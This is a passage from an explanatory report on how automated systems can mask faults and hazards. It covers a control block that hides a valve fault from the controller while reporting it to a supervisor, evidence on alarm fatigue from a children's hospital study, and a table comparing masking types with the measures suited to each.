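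A fault hidden from the controller can still be reported to a supervisor, a person or program that decides whether to reduce the load, schedule a repair or shut down. The engineers or a diagnosis program must identify the fault before they can calculate the block, because the equations contain B_f, and they can send that information straight to the supervisor. The supervisor can also watch x_Δ and the difference between u and u_f, which show how much the block is compensating. The controller doesn't need this information, because its only task is to keep the level steady and it cannot have the valve replaced. MAXC's circuits also hid faults from the programs, but because there was no log of the corrections, the engineers could not see the faults either.

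The separation works only if operators see the real measurement. When x_Δ is not zero, the controller receives a deliberately false one, and a display connected to that signal would show where a healthy plant would be. The method also depends on a correct diagnosis. If the valve actually delivers 60 percent, less than diagnosed, the block makes up only part of the loss and the controller masks the rest in the ordinary way.

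### Do more alerts make people ignore them?

Most of these measures involve notifying someone, and people who receive too many warnings stop responding. Some of the clearest evidence comes from hospitals. *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017) used footage of nurses caring for 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms, about 0.4 percent, called for action. The nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment.

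But the nurses responded to some alarms faster than others. They responded to alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes. If a child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, they took 5.5 minutes, compared with 10.7 otherwise. The study was observational, and the nurses often had good reason to finish another task first. Still, the pattern suggests that people learn which alarms are worth answering, so a rare and specific alert may remain useful even on a noisy ward.

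When a fault develops slowly, designers can make alerts rare with little downside. In the tank example, doubling the alarm threshold made false alarms far rarer and delayed detection of the growing leak by only a few minutes. When a hazard can do damage within seconds, waiting for more evidence is too risky, and it is better for the machine to act than to add another warning. The Air France crew received many alerts at once, and according to AVweb, the researchers thought this added to the confusion.

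Too few alerts can be as harmful as too many. In nine of the 11 Tesla crashes for which investigators had data, the car had given no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute. In its guidance, the FAA cautions against nuisance alerts but still asks for a warning before the autopilot reaches its limit. Alarm fatigue is therefore a reason to log routine corrections and keep alarms for conditions that someone must act on immediately.

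| How the hazard is masked | Measures that suit it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counteracting its effects | Alert on sustained correction; moving controls; staged handover; fault-hiding block that reports to a supervisor | No build-up to warn of when sensor data vanish suddenly |
| Blocking the view | Speed and headway matched to what the system can see; sensor data shared between vehicles | Slower or sparser traffic; few vehicles have the equipment |
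| Filtering inputs or actions | Blocked inputs sent to the downstream team; gradual removal; stopping or reducing service when the filter fails | Sensitive logs; refusal of harmless requests |
| Human correction | Automatic record of each correction; scheduled work without the help; a safe place to stop if nobody answers | Some loss of performance during practice; a record covers only the errors people notice |
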